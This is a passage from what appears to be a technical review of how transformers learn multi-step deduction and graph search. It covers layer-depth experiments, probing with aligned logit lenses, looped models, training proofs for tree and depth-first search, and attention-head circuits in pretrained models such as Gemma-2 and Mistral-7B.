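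To discourage shortcuts, they paired each puzzle with a nearly identical one that has the opposite answer. To make an unprovable query provable, their program adds a rule that completes a proof and deletes another rule with the same conclusion. In the other direction, it removes rules or facts one at a time until the proof breaks, usually adding a harmless replacement for each. If *φ* is a list of surface features, such as the number of rules, and a linear classifier with weights *w* has to separate the two puzzles by a margin *ε*, then

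$$\lVert w\rVert \ge \frac{\varepsilon}{\lVert \varphi(C_1)-\varphi(C_2)\rVert}$$

The more alike the puzzles *C*<sub>1</sub> and *C*<sub>2</sub> are, the larger the weights must be, and weight decay penalizes large weights. The pairs reduced the correlation between the number of rules and the answer from 0.277 to 0.019, partly because the new puzzles have the opposite bias, with a correlation of −0.247. A model that could tell new puzzles from original ones could still exploit both correlations.

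Vompa and Tammet also replaced the causal mask with two-way attention over the problem. If A∧B→C comes before A→B in the list, a causal mask prevents the positions of the earlier rule from receiving the information that B holds.

The last change was to train each model on direct answers and chains of thought together. Each training sequence contains a problem followed by both a direct answer and a chain of thought, which lists new conclusions until it reaches the query or no more can be derived. The attention mask hides the direct answer and the chain of thought from each other, so the model can't copy the direct answer from the written steps. Training on the steps can improve the direct answer only by changing the weights that both tasks share.

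The researchers trained models with all 16 combinations of these three changes and the presence or absence of MLPs. The table shows the average gain for direct answers on LP puzzles, in percentage points. The error bars are standard deviations across matched pairs of models.

| Change | Up to 30 predicates, depth 0–6 | Up to 30 predicates, depth 7–12 | Up to 60 predicates, depth 0–6 | Up to 60 predicates, depth 7–12 |
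|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 18.9 ± 8.4 | 5.3 ± 4.6 | 15.4 ± 7.7 | 0.6 ± 1.1 |
| Two-way attention | 8.4 ± 7.1 | 2.8 ± 2.5 | 7.1 ± 6.7 | 1.0 ± 0.7 |
| Paired puzzles, with joint training | 7.1 ± 3.0 | 9.2 ± 2.3 | 7.9 ± 2.6 | 7.8 ± 0.9 |
| Paired puzzles, without joint training | −0.6 ± 7.8 | 2.2 ± 2.0 | 0.0 ± 8.0 | 7.8 ± 1.3 |

With none of the changes, the model without MLPs correctly answered 56.8 per cent of LP puzzles of the size and depth it was trained on, and with all three it answered 85.7 per cent. Joint training made no clear difference to the chain of thought itself (−0.8 ± 6.3 points), but two-way attention improved it by 6.0 ± 4.9 points.

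Without joint training, the paired puzzles lowered accuracy on the training distribution by 27.5 ± 14.6 points. Vompa and Tammet suggest that a model that depends on shortcuts has nothing left to learn from once those shortcuts are gone. Their explanation fits the failures of answer-only training on other puzzles. The written steps apparently provide the missing training signal. The single-sequence format isn't necessary, because mixing separate direct and chain-of-thought examples worked equally well.

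The pairs also double the amount of data, so Vompa and Tammet repeated the comparison with equal numbers of puzzles and three runs per model. Paired puzzles still raised accuracy on LP from 76.9 to 85.1 per cent, but that gain has a spread of 6.4 points and is not statistically significant with only three runs. The gain of 7.4 ± 2.7 points at depths 7 to 12 is more reliable.

### From 8 layers to 128

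With all three changes in place, more layers brought direct answers close to the chain of thought. These are the accuracies on LP puzzles with up to 30 predicates:

| Layers | Direct, depth 0–6 | CoT, depth 0–6 | Direct, depth 7–12 | CoT, depth 7–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 85.7% | 97.4% | 62.7% | 87.1% |
| 16 | 96.6% | 98.7% | 60.3% | 83.5% |
| 32 | 99.6% | 99.8% | 72.0% | 92.3% |
| 48 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 76.2% | 93.9% |
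| 64 | 99.9% | 100.0% | 81.8% | 98.3% |
| 96 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 77.8% | 96.0% |
| 128 | 100.0% | 99.9% | 93.2% | 98.3% |

Vompa and Tammet count the gap as closed when direct answers are within one percentage point of the chain of thought at every depth and stay that close in all larger models. Closing the gap took 48 layers for LP, 24 for LP\* and 16 for RP. With up to 60 predicates, it took 32, 64 and 8 layers, respectively.

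Adding width helped less than adding depth. An eight-layer model with 16 heads has roughly as many parameters as the 128-layer model, but it solved only 90.6 per cent of the LP puzzles of trained size and depth. Training the base model four times as long brought it to 87.2 per cent. Depth didn't help without joint training. Models trained on direct answers alone scored 65.6 per cent with eight layers, 53.9 with 16 and 61.6 with 32.

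It is puzzling that the model needs 48 layers, because Zhang and colleagues' construction solves depth-6 problems with eight layers. That construction uses MLPs to check the premises, but adding MLPs to the trained eight-layer model improved its score on LP by only 3.9 ± 2.9 points. The extra layers may make the procedure easier to learn or more tolerant of errors. Yao and colleagues found that the number of layers required grows linearly with the number of steps in chain tasks that use one fact per step. Vompa and Tammet kept the reasoning depth in training fixed, so their results don't show whether the same holds for rules with several premises.

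Chain of thought still improved accuracy on LP and LP\* problems deeper than those seen in training. On LP\* puzzles with up to 30 predicates, the 128-layer model scored 99.5 per cent with written steps and 90.9 per cent without. A deep enough transformer can thus learn vertical reasoning that matches horizontal reasoning at the depths it was trained on, but horizontal reasoning transfers better to deeper proofs.

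The one exception was deep RP puzzles with up to 60 predicates, where the same model answered 88.9 per cent correctly when it replied directly and 81.0 per cent with a chain of thought. Larger puzzles produce longer chains, which give the model more chances to make a mistake, so the gap closed here partly because accuracy with a chain of thought fell.

### Reading provability at every position

If a model chains forward silently, it has to keep track of which predicates it has already derived. Vompa and Tammet looked for this record throughout the problem statement. The ordinary logit lens reads intermediate layers poorly, because the format of the vectors changes along the way, so they first aligned each layer with the last one. For layer *ℓ*, they took the vectors *H<sup>ℓ</sup>* from a sample of training puzzles and found the orthogonal matrix, a rotation or reflection, that brings them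 closest to the last layer's vectors *H<sup>L</sup>*:

$$R^{\ell} = \underset{R^{T}R=I}{\arg\min}\ \lVert H^{\ell}R-H^{L}\rVert_F$$

This is known as the Procrustes problem. The researchers then treated each rotated vector as if it were the model's final output and compared the resulting scores for "provable" and "unprovable".

The method has less freedom than an ordinary linear probe. Vompa and Tammet fitted the rotation to the vectors rather than to the correct answers. A rotation also preserves all distances and angles, so it can't separate two groups that the layer has left mixed. The method will miss anything the model stores in a format unrelated to its final answer.

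They applied the probe to the tokens of LP puzzles within the trained depth and compared its predictions with a logic solver's output. The F1 score rose with the number of layers in the model. The vectors in deeper models therefore show more reliably which intermediate predicates follow from the facts, even though the model only has to answer the query. Forward chaining would produce this pattern, because it has to establish B before it can use A∧B→C.

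Joint training on direct answers and chains of thought complicates this reading. The model takes information from the same problem positions for both, and vectors that mark which predicates follow would help with both. It could therefore use these vectors mainly to write the chain of thought. One could test this by changing the stored status of one intermediate predicate to see whether the direct answer changes too.

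Vompa and Tammet describe their conclusions as interpretations of the evidence. They warn that when causal tracing uses more powerful, nonlinear methods, a flexible enough mapping can match any network to any algorithm, even if the network can't do the task. They also doubt that their models use only one algorithm.

### Deriving facts or deriving rules

The alternative they consider is rule synthesis, which combines rules before using any facts. For example, it combines A→B and B→C into A→C. When each rule has one premise, the number of steps a combined rule can cover doubles with each round, as when a model merges reachable sets.

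When rules have several premises, this strategy can require storing many long combined rules. If D∧E→F is a rule, and D follows from A∧B and E from G∧H, the combined rule is A∧B∧G∧H→F, with four premises. If D and E can each be derived in two ways, F has four combined rules. The number of combined rules can grow exponentially, while forward chaining only has to store one yes or no for each predicate.

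Vompa and Tammet applied the aligned probe to the query token at each layer to find out which strategy an eight-layer model uses. On RP puzzles whose rules all have one premise, the probe assigned high confidence to the right answer for most puzzles after about log<sub>2</sub> *δ* layers, where *δ* is the depth. With three premises per rule, this took about *δ* layers. A puzzle of depth 6 would therefore take about three layers with one-premise rules and about six with three-premise rules. They take this as support for rule synthesis on simple rules and forward chaining on complex ones.

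The difference is suggestive, but a model can also reach an early answer through a shortcut. A two-layer model solved 85 per cent of the one-premise RP puzzles at depth 6, although doubling covers only four steps in two layers. With three premises per rule, it solved only 59 per cent. Statistical features may be more informative when the rules are simple, and that alone would make the probe confident sooner.

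Neither strategy explains all the results, as Vompa and Tammet acknowledge. Forward chaining shouldn't need 48 layers for six rounds. Rule synthesis might need a lot of computation, but it is unclear why that would require extra layers. Rule synthesis also wouldn't mark intermediate predicates as provable, since combining A→B and B→C into A→C doesn't establish B. Vompa and Tammet suspect that the models do something in between.

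### Using the same layer again

Forward chaining repeats one operation, and Zhang and colleagues' hand-set weights are the same in every layer after the first. Vompa and Tammet therefore also trained a Universal Transformer, a design from 2019, in which a single layer runs eight times.

With an MLP in this layer, the model solved 95.9 ± 1.5 per cent of LP puzzles of trained size and depth, compared with 89.1 ± 2.2 per cent for eight separate layers with MLPs. Without MLPs, sharing the weights made no clear difference. On LP, the probe's predictions became confident only after at least as many repetitions as the puzzle's depth, which fits forward chaining. On RP, they became confident sooner, which Vompa and Tammet attribute to shortcuts rather than rule synthesis.

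Weight sharing didn't help beyond the trained depth, where both models scored 63.4 per cent. Eight repetitions, at one round each, are too few for proofs of depth 9 to 12.

However, a looped model can repeat its layers more times in use than in training. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a block of four layers. The models learn facts during training instead of reading rules in the prompt. Each question gives a starting entity and a list of relations to follow, as in "the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*", but uses artificial tokens for names and relations.

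In the two-step version, 5 per cent of the 40,000 facts never appeared as part of a longer question during training. Ordinary transformers with four or eight layers never learned to combine two such facts. The looped models did, though long after they had memorized the training data. Probing and patching suggest that the ordinary model failed because it identified the entity that links the two facts only in its last layers, too late to look up the second fact. The looped model can use the same stored facts again on its next pass.

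To teach longer chains, Kohli and colleagues lengthened the training questions one step at a time. A model trained with eight passes learned chains of up to 16 steps and solved chains of up to 24 with more passes at test time. Ordinary transformers with up to 24 layers did not extrapolate this way. Too many passes hurt performance, because the correct answer's lead over the highest-scoring wrong answer peaked and then shrank. Varying the number of passes during training slowed this decline.

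An earlier version of the experiment had seemed far more successful because models trained on up to 40 steps solved chains of 80. But activation patching on a 60-step chain showed that only the last few relations affected the answer, since in that dataset they often determined it almost completely. Kohli and colleagues then rebuilt the data so that each relation maps the entities one to one and the last relations alone no longer determine the answer.

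Each step in these chains needs only one fact, and the steps follow the order in which the question lists the relations. Results on them therefore do not show whether extra passes would also extend deduction with several premises. One could test this directly by training the Universal Transformer of Vompa and Tammet with varying numbers of repetitions and then running it with 12 or more on the deeper LP puzzles.

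## Proofs that training can find these strategies

A transformer may be able to represent a procedure and still never learn it. Zhang and colleagues point out that the BERT weights they set by hand prove only that a solution exists. The BERT models they trained often failed on puzzles from a generator not used in training.

An existence theorem shows that some setting of the weights solves a task. The eight-layer buffer model that Wang and colleagues built by hand supports the same kind of claim. A training theorem also shows that gradient descent reaches such weights from a certain starting point on certain data. With either kind of theorem, we still need probes and interventions to find out what a particular trained network does. Training theorems are rarer because proving one means following the weights through the whole of training, which usually requires a much simplified model.

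### Up the tree and back down

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent*, proved that gradient descent can train a one-layer transformer to solve the tree puzzle of Brinkmann and colleagues by writing out its steps. In the version they call backward reasoning, the model writes the path from the goal up to the root. In the version they call forward reasoning, it has to produce the path from the root to the goal, but it writes the upward path first, so the search runs backward in both.

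One layer is enough because each edge enters the model as a single vector, with the parent's embedding in one half and the child's in the other. In an ordinary prompt the two nodes are separate tokens, and the six-layer tree model uses its first layer to join them. The construction requires the node embeddings to be linearly independent, and the training proof requires them to be orthonormal, meaning that each has length 1 and is at right angles to the others.

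For the upward path, one attention head looks for the edge whose child is the current node. If *a<sub>i</sub>* is the embedding of node *i*, its trainable matrix *B* has to satisfy

$$a_i^{T}B\,a_j = \begin{cases}\alpha & \text{if } i=j\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The right edge then gets a score of *α* and every other vector a score of 0. With *n* vectors in the input, the softmax gives the right edge a weight of

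$$\frac{e^{\alpha}}{e^{\alpha}+n-1}$$

A tree with four nodes has five input vectors, three for its edges and one each for the root and the goal. The head's attention weight on the matching edge is 97 per cent at *α* = 5 and 99.98 per cent at *α* = 10. The head copies that edge, and the parent in it becomes the next node to look up.

To come back down, the model needs a second head and a tag on every vector, here called "up" or "down". The given edges and the root marker have the tag "down", and the goal marker has the tag "up". The first head finds an edge and swaps its two nodes, while the second head supplies the tag for the new vector. In this tree, the root is A and the goal is D:

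```
A ─┬─ B
   └─ C ── D
```

| Step | Current node and tag | Edge found by the first head | Source of the new tag | Vector written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D, up | Given edge (C, D) | Goal marker | (D, C), up |
| 2 | C, up | Given edge (A, C) | Goal marker and step 1 | (C, A), up |
| 3 | A, up | (C, A) from step 2 | Root marker | (A, C), down |
| 4 | C, down | (D, C) from step 1 | Vectors with the tag "down" | (C, D), down |

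The second node in each written vector becomes the current node, so the model visits C, A, C and D. The first head attends more to vectors whose tag differs from the current tag. It therefore uses the given edges on the way up and the steps already written on the way down. Those steps don't include B, so the fork at A no longer requires a choice.

At step 3, no given edge ends in A, and the first head's best match is the step the model has just written. The second head now matches the root marker, because A is the current node. If the construction's adjustable constants are close to the values that training approaches, the root marker scores 1.75*α* and the best vector with the tag "up" scores 1.25*α*. The tag switches to "down", and the model starts to descend.

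Yang and colleagues trained all the matrices that determine attention from zero, using plain gradient descent on the squared error. Every training tree is a perfect binary tree of the same depth *m*, with random node labels and a random leaf as the goal. For the upward path, the training loss falls below *ε* after at most

$$T = O\!\left(\frac{mS}{\eta\varepsilon}\log\frac{Nm}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

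steps, where *S* is the number of available labels, *N* the number of nodes per tree and *η* the learning rate. The two-stage task takes longer, with 1/*ε* replaced by 1/*ε*<sup>3/2</sup> apart from logarithmic factors, and its proof also needs large trees and a small learning rate. In both cases, the weights approach those of the construction.

The theorems also cover new trees of any shape and path length, as long as the labels appeared in training and training lasts long enough. Yang and colleagues tested this on 1,024 random trees whose nodes had up to three children. The models were trained only on binary trees, of depth 4 for the upward task and depth 3 for the two-stage task. The test loss approached zero on both tasks, and the weights changed as predicted.

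Yang and colleagues fix the value matrices before training, so the first head can output only nodes and the second only tags. Training finds where each head should attend, but the specialization they describe as learned is partly built in.

### Why depth-first search needs a second layer

Directed graphs, unlike trees, can have cycles and several routes into a node. Ma and Sojoudi therefore studied depth-first search, in which the model writes each move as it explores. It moves to an unvisited child if there is one, and otherwise returns to the node from which it first reached the current one. The search runs forward from the root, and its basic form uses the goal only to know when to stop.

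They measure a layer's representation size as the number of heads *H*, times the embedding width *d*, times the number of bits *p* per coordinate. Up to a constant factor, this is how much information the layer can deliver to one position. For graphs with *N* nodes, they proved that

$$\text{one layer: } Hdp=\Omega(N^2), \qquad \text{two layers: } Hdp=O(N\log N) \text{ is enough.}$$

The lower bound applies even to naming a node's only child, when the rest of the graph has many edges. In the proof, one party hides one bit in the target of each of *M* edges. A second party then picks one edge and makes the queried node that edge's source, so the model must output the edge's target, which reveals the bit. In a single layer, the vector at a target's position doesn't yet contain the edge's source, so what the targets contribute to the last position can't depend on which edge the second party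 picked. That contribution must therefore carry all *M* bits. A graph with *N* nodes can hold about *N*<sup>2</sup>/9 such edges.

This is consistent with the one-layer result for trees, because there each edge arrives already joined. It does not apply to parameters or running time. Ma and Sojoudi note that the matrices in both cases have on the order of *N*<sup>2</sup> entries, and that the description of a dense graph is also that long.

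With two layers, the first joins each edge's target to its source and each written node to the one before it. Two heads in the second layer compete to determine the next move:

- The forward head adds a score of *c*<sub>1</sub> to every child of the current node and subtracts *c*<sub>1</sub> for every time a node appears in the written search.
- The backtracking head reads the written moves into and out of the current node. Each completed trip to a child includes a departure and a return, which cancel. Only the move from the parent remains, and it gives the parent a score of *c*<sub>2</sub>.

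Because *c*<sub>1</sub> is larger than *c*<sub>2</sub>, the model backtracks only when it has no unvisited child to move to. In the four-node tree, suppose it moves from A to B first. B has no children, so A gets the highest score, *c*<sub>2</sub>. Back at A, the penalty for having visited B cancels B's score, C gets *c*<sub>1</sub>, and the model continues to C and D. It has written A, B, A, C, D. A search from the goal would have avoided the detour to B.

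### What more layers add

With *k* ≥ 3 layers, the lookahead grows to 1 + 2<sup>*k*−3</sup> edges, because each edge position stores the nodes reachable from its two ends and each extra layer doubles the distance covered. This construction lets every position attend to every other, and it comes with no proof that training finds it.

A longer lookahead doesn't guarantee a short search. If a node has edges to both V and the goal, and V also has an edge to the goal, a model with a lookahead of 2 accepts either move, so it may go through V even though the goal is one step away.

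Ma and Sojoudi also calculated the efficiency of a better policy that always picks the child closest to the goal, if any is within range. They define efficiency as the shortest distance to the goal divided by the number of moves. For lookahead *L* and *n* reachable nodes, with *n* ≥ *L* + 2, its worst-case value is

$$\frac{L+1}{2n-L-3}$$

With 41 reachable nodes, the formula gives:

| Layers | Lookahead | Worst-case efficiency |
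|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 4% |
| 5 | 5 | 8% |
| 6 | 9 | 14% |
| 7 | 17 | 29% |
| 8 | 33 | 74% |

Ma and Sojoudi have not shown that a transformer with these numbers of layers can carry out the better policy.

### One training graph with changing labels

The training theorem covers only the two-layer search. Ma and Sojoudi train the four matrices that determine where the second layer's two heads attend. They keep the first layer and the second layer's value and output matrices fixed. The second layer uses linear attention, with no softmax.

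All the training examples use the same graph with different node labels. A chain of three edges leads to a hub with *K* children, and the goal is a separate, unreachable node. The model trains on the part of the search that enters the hub, visits each child in turn and then leaves the way it came. Because the labels are random, weights that start by treating all nodes alike continue to do so. Each matrix then has one value on its diagonal and another everywhere else, which leaves only eight numbers to track.

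After training time *t* with learning rate *α*, the scores of an unvisited child and of a parent other than the root are

$$F = 2\log(\alpha t)+O(1), \qquad R = \log(\alpha t)+O(1)$$

The gap between them grows like log(*αt*), so the probability of backtracking too early falls like 1/(*αt*). The theorem bounds the worst loss over every directed graph with *N* nodes and every valid search:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{gen}} \le C_{N,K}\,(\alpha t)^{-(N-1)/N}$$

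The exponent is slightly weaker than −1 because the training examples never include a return to the root, so the model learns that move more slowly. Ma and Sojoudi provide computer-checked proofs of all their theorems.

Training on one graph shape is enough to learn a search that works on all others. This is less surprising given that the fixed parts of the model already contain most of the procedure, and the eight trained numbers are too few to memorize paths.

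Ma and Sojoudi tested the predictions with 16 nodes and a hub with eight children. They trained the full matrices for 10 million steps, using 128 random relabellings at each step, and also solved the equations for the eight numbers over a much longer time. The child's score grew 1.97 times as fast as log *t* in training and 1.99 times as fast in the equations, where the theorem predicts 2. The parent's score grew 0.99 and 1.00 times as fast, where it predicts 1.

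The test set contained 64,325 search states, most of them from 300 random graphs. The model chose a valid move in 91 per cent of the states after 2,000 training steps, and in all of them after about 400,000. The last errors came from nodes with an edge back to their parent, because the parent is then also a visited child and both heads can add to its score. Such states made up 9 per cent of the test set, which accounts for the errors at 2,000 steps.

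The starting weights also matter, because if all the trainable entries start out equal, the backtracking head may get no training signal and stay off forever. This happens in exact arithmetic if the slope of the ReLU function at zero follows a convention used by common software libraries. Either rounding errors or random sampling is enough to switch the head on. The theorem avoids the problem by assuming that the diagonal entries of two matrices start out slightly larger.

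### How close the idealized models are to trained ones

These experiments confirm the mathematics, but they use the same simplified model as the proof. The transformers in the earlier sections had to learn to join edges, store results and attend to the right positions together. Most of Maltoni and Ferrara's smallest implication models did not learn all of this in the training they received. The theorem can't explain those failures because it covers only training after the first layer has formed.

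Proofs of this kind often fix the first layer. *Emergence of Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) also fixed it, for models that feed a hidden vector back into the network instead of a written token. An existence theorem in *Reasoning by Superposition* (2025) had shown that two layers can use such vectors to follow many paths at once. *Emergence of Superposition* proved that training can produce this search in a simplified model, again with linear attention. Yet when Aswal and colleagues examined Coconut, a trained model of this type, its performance on a graph task barely depended on its hidden vectors. A proof that training can produce a mechanism is therefore weak evidence that a real model depends on it.

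The assumption of symmetric data is more realistic. It holds if the generator assigns node numbers at random, as Saparov and colleagues' balanced generator does, but not for the original tree generator, whose numbering is biased.

The choice of training examples can decide what the model learns. Ye and colleagues proved this for the edge-counting shortcut in their undirected graphs. They split each layer's weights into a part that extends known connections through neighbouring nodes and a part that counts edges. Both grow at first. If most graphs are within the model's range, training then suppresses the edge-counting part, because it wrongly connects separate pieces of a graph. Connected graphs beyond that range strengthen it, because only edge counting can give the right answer for them. In their experiments, a few such graphs did no harm, but a model trained only on very short distances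 didn't generalize to longer ones.

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion for reinforcement learning. Its one-layer model starts at a node on one of two separate chains and has to name that chain's last node. The model may write any nodes before its answer, and the reward depends only on the answer. If enough training examples start near the end of a chain, the model learns in polynomial time to follow the edges one by one. If every example starts at least a fixed fraction of the chain's length away from the end, the model's behaviour barely changes for a time exponential in that length.

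They found the same pattern when they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a pretrained language model, on systems of equations. Training only on the hardest problems gave 52.9 per cent accuracy on those problems, while an even mixture of difficulties gave 96.2 per cent. A mixture that left out the hardest third of the difficulty levels still gave 91.6 per cent.

Most of these theorems concern written steps. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) covers silent steps, for the task of deciding whether a fixed selection of *k* bits contains an odd number of ones. A model with log<sub>2</sub> *k* layers learns to combine the bits in pairs as training removes the written steps in stages, much like Xu and colleagues' curriculum for star graphs. The proof analyzes a procedure that trains a layer with a single large gradient step and then rounds the weights. The relevant bits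 stay in the same places, so the model does not have to search a shuffled list.

The theorems also reveal little about how difficulty grows with problem size. In Ma and Sojoudi's bound, the constant *C<sub>N,K</sub>* depends on the number of nodes in an unspecified way, so the bound can't explain why depth-first search became harder for Saparov and colleagues' models to learn as the graphs grew.

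### Does training prefer a direction?

The proofs show that gradient descent can train a model to chain in either direction, but the training examples largely determine which. Yang and colleagues' examples start with the path from the goal to the root, so their model learns to chain backward. Ma and Sojoudi's examples are searches from the root, so their model learns to chain forward. Zhu and colleagues also use paths that start at the root. Ye and colleagues' graphs are undirected, so the distinction between forward and backward doesn't apply.

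Ran-Milo and colleagues come closer to a real test because their examples don't prescribe the steps. Their model learns to move forward, but the theorem assumes that forward steps are more likely than backward ones before training starts. The model also isn't given the goal node, since finding it is the task.

Ran-Milo and colleagues gave the trained Qwen model problems that specified which variable to find and whose relevant equations formed a single chain. They then used a language model to classify 100 of its correct solutions. In 98 of them, the Qwen model traced the chain back from the requested variable and then calculated the values forward. Yang and colleagues explicitly taught a similar two-stage procedure, but Ran-Milo and colleagues rewarded only the answer and the output format. The model may have learned this habit in pretraining. The equations also make it easier to work backward,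 because each one contains the variables needed for the next step back.

None of these theorems covers the six-layer tree model, which learned to search backward internally even though its training outputs ran forward.

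## Tests for the same strategies in larger pretrained models

To study deduction in language models trained on ordinary text, researchers have to find the circuits that perform it among hundreds of attention heads. They have used two kinds of task. In one, the prompt contains the rules and facts, as in most of the small-model puzzles, and attention can look them up. In the other, the model's weights store the facts, and the model has to recall one fact to determine which one to recall next. A mechanism found in one kind of task may not exist in the other.

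### One rule and four groups of heads

*A Implies B* (2024) traces how Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-27B solve short problems in propositional logic, such as this one (abbreviated here):

```
Rules:     A or B → C,  D → E
Facts:     A true, B false, D true
Question:  C?
```

The prompt includes a few solved examples, and the models then write a short proof such as "A is true. A or B implies C; C True." The analysis focuses on the first letter of the proof. To write A, the model has to find the right rule and a fact that satisfies it before writing anything, so this step is vertical reasoning. Mistral-7B solved about 70 per cent of the "or" problems and Gemma-2-9B about 83 per cent. Gemma-2-27B solved 86 per cent of a harder set that also included "and".

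If the question asks about E instead of C, the proof has to start with D. The researchers ran both versions, patched attention heads from one into the other, and looked for heads that moved the output from A towards D. In Gemma-2-9B they found 13, which fall into four groups:

| Group | What it does | Example | Share of the head's attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-locating heads | From the C in the question, find the rule that concludes C | Layer 19 | Over 85% on that rule's conclusion |
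| Mover heads | Copy the result to the colon before the answer | Layer 23 | About 50% on the question's C |
| Fact-processing heads | From the colon, find the relevant fact | Layer 26 | About 60% on the correct fact |
| Decision heads | Pick out the letter to write | Layer 30 | About 80% on the correct letter |

Further interventions tested these roles separately. Swapping the two rules leaves the answer unchanged but moves the rule that the rule-locating heads have to find. Patching in the keys from the swapped version affected those heads most, while flipping the truth values of A and B most affected the fact-processing heads.

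To test whether the four groups of heads are enough, the researchers let only these heads respond to the actual question and froze all the other heads at their outputs for the alternative question. A score of 1 means the model favors the right letter as strongly as it normally does, and a score of −1 means it favors the other question's letter just as strongly.

| Heads that respond to the actual question | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
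|---|---|---|
| None | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| All four groups | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| All except rule-locating heads | −0.97 | −1.02 |
| All except mover heads | −0.40 | −0.99 |
| All except fact-processing heads | 0.17 | −0.25 |
| All except decision heads | −1.11 | −0.89 |

This is stronger evidence than attention patterns alone, but it doesn't mean that 13 heads solve the problem by themselves. The two prompts are identical up to the question, so the frozen heads still supply everything the model has computed about the rules and facts before that point. The MLPs also weren't frozen. The circuit explains how the question determines which answer is selected, but much of the earlier computation may take place elsewhere.

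### Backward, but only by one rule

The models use the question first, then the rule, then the fact, so they work backward from the goal. The rule-locating heads resemble the deduction heads of the tree model because they search for a rule by its conclusion. But the premises of that rule are already among the facts, so the model never needs a second backward step, and the experiment can't show whether these heads would repeat the search on a longer chain.

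The task also favours this order, because the proof has to begin with a premise of the queried rule. *A Implies B* describes the models as "lazy", meaning that they do little with the rules and facts until they reach the question. The main search for heads can't establish this, because the causal mask prevents a change to the question from affecting activations at earlier positions. Any conclusions the model had already drawn there would be the same in both runs, so patching would miss them. A probe for the truth of C, applied before the question, would be a better test.

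Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, appear to find the opposite order. They studied four models from the Qwen3, Llama-3.1 and Mistral families on 11 types of logical rule, with one or two steps. They replaced the activations for one part of the prompt at a time with averages. Replacing the facts did the most damage in early layers, the logical expression in middle layers, and the question in late layers. The order stayed the same when the expression came before the facts in the prompt.

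These stages show when each part of the prompt matters, but not whether the deduction runs forward or backward. A backward search also needs the facts to be encoded early, and the question comes last in both versions, where the model has to assemble its answer. One result does suggest forward work. In a prompt such as "A is True, B is False, C = (¬A or ¬B). C is", patching the end of the expression in the middle layers moved the model towards the right answer. That position comes before the question, so it must already hold something derived from the facts. This example has only one expression, so the model can evaluate it before reaching the question. In *A Implies B* there are two rules, and which one matters depends on the question.

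Pretrained models can also follow a forward procedure when they write out their steps. Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, gave five models solved examples that start from the known facts and, at each step, choose premises, apply a rule and add its conclusion to those facts. For each choice within a step, about 3 per cent of the attention heads were enough to restore most of the correct behaviour. Removing the heads for all the choices lowered the accuracy of phi-4, a Microsoft model, to 35 per cent on ProntoQA and 41 per cent on ProofWriter, another logic benchmark, while removing random heads did little harm. As in the small models, the written steps follow the direction of the examples, so they are not evidence of a preference for forward reasoning.

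### A similar puzzle in a three-layer model

*A Implies B* also directly tests whether a small model's circuit predicts a large one's. The researchers trained transformers from scratch on a version of the puzzle with chains one rule longer. One chain is simple, such as P→T→S, and the other joins two branches with "and" or "or". The smallest model that solved every test problem had three layers with three heads each and no MLPs.

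In layer 2, this model adds a signal at the question's position that shows which chain the question is about. For the simple chain, a linear probe can already read the first letter of the answer at that position with over 97 per cent accuracy, and layer 3 only has to copy it. For the branching chain, the first two layers supply a partial answer, and layer 3 combines it with the letters at the start of the two branches. The model doesn't have four separate groups of heads.

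Subtracting the signal on simple-chain problems made the model write the correct first letter for the branching chain instead. Adding it on branching-chain problems sent more than 95 per cent of layer 3's attention to the question, but in more than 90 per cent of cases the model still didn't write the correct letter for the simple chain. The signal therefore controls what layer 3 attends to but doesn't contain the answer.

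Studying only the three-layer model would have led to the wrong prediction about Gemma and Mistral. The reason is less clear, because the comparison changes depth, training data and chain length at once. A three-layer model has little room to run four stages in sequence, so it probably had to merge some of them. Training a deeper model only on the puzzle would help separate these explanations.

*How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports a more optimistic result, in which a small model's behaviour predicted both a failure in pretrained models and a way to overcome it. The small model, a three-layer transformer, had to combine two premises and ignore irrelevant ones. It guessed among the candidates for a long time, then jumped to 100 per cent accuracy. Pretrained models also tend to guess when the prompt contains distracting premises, and Pan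 and colleagues report that fine-tuning can move them to a procedure that retrieves the intermediate result first.

### Joining stored facts

To say when Barack's wife was born, a model has to recall that she is Michelle (the bridge entity) and then recall Michelle's date of birth. Pan and colleagues find broad agreement that early layers often identify the bridge and later layers use it. In one experiment they describe, copying a vector from a later layer back into an earlier one corrected some wrong answers, apparently because the model had found the bridge too late to use it. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (Venuto and Venuto, 2026) reports that this worked for up to 66 per cent of the failed questions. Kohli and colleagues' looped models avoid the same problem by running their layers again.

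Researchers disagree about how often models follow this route. Some answers come from a direct association between the first and last entities, and several routes may run in parallel. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, add evidence that is hard to reconcile with a strict sequence. They tested GPT-J-6B and Llama3-8B on questions with two to four steps, or hops, and analyzed those for which the model answered both the whole question and each step correctly.

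To read the models' internal vectors, they used Patchscopes, a method that inserts a vector into a second prompt and lets the model continue the text. If the continuation mentions Michelle, the vector counts as containing her. They recorded the first layer at which each entity became readable, looking for the first bridge at the subject of the question and for the final answer at the question's last token. In Llama3-8B, the answer often came first:

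| Hops | Questions with both entities readable | Answer readable in an earlier layer | Answer readable in an earlier layer or the same one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 258 | 37.2% | 42.6% |
| 3 | 185 | 46.0% | 58.9% |
| 4 | 116 | 69.8% | 80.2% |

Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion. In their main text, they report no inversion for two-hop questions, but they are referring to averages, and inversion still occurs on 37 per cent of individual questions. On four-hop questions, the averages are inverted too, since the answer appears at layer 4.2 and the first bridge at layer 5.6. In GPT-J, the answer always appears later than the first bridge on average.

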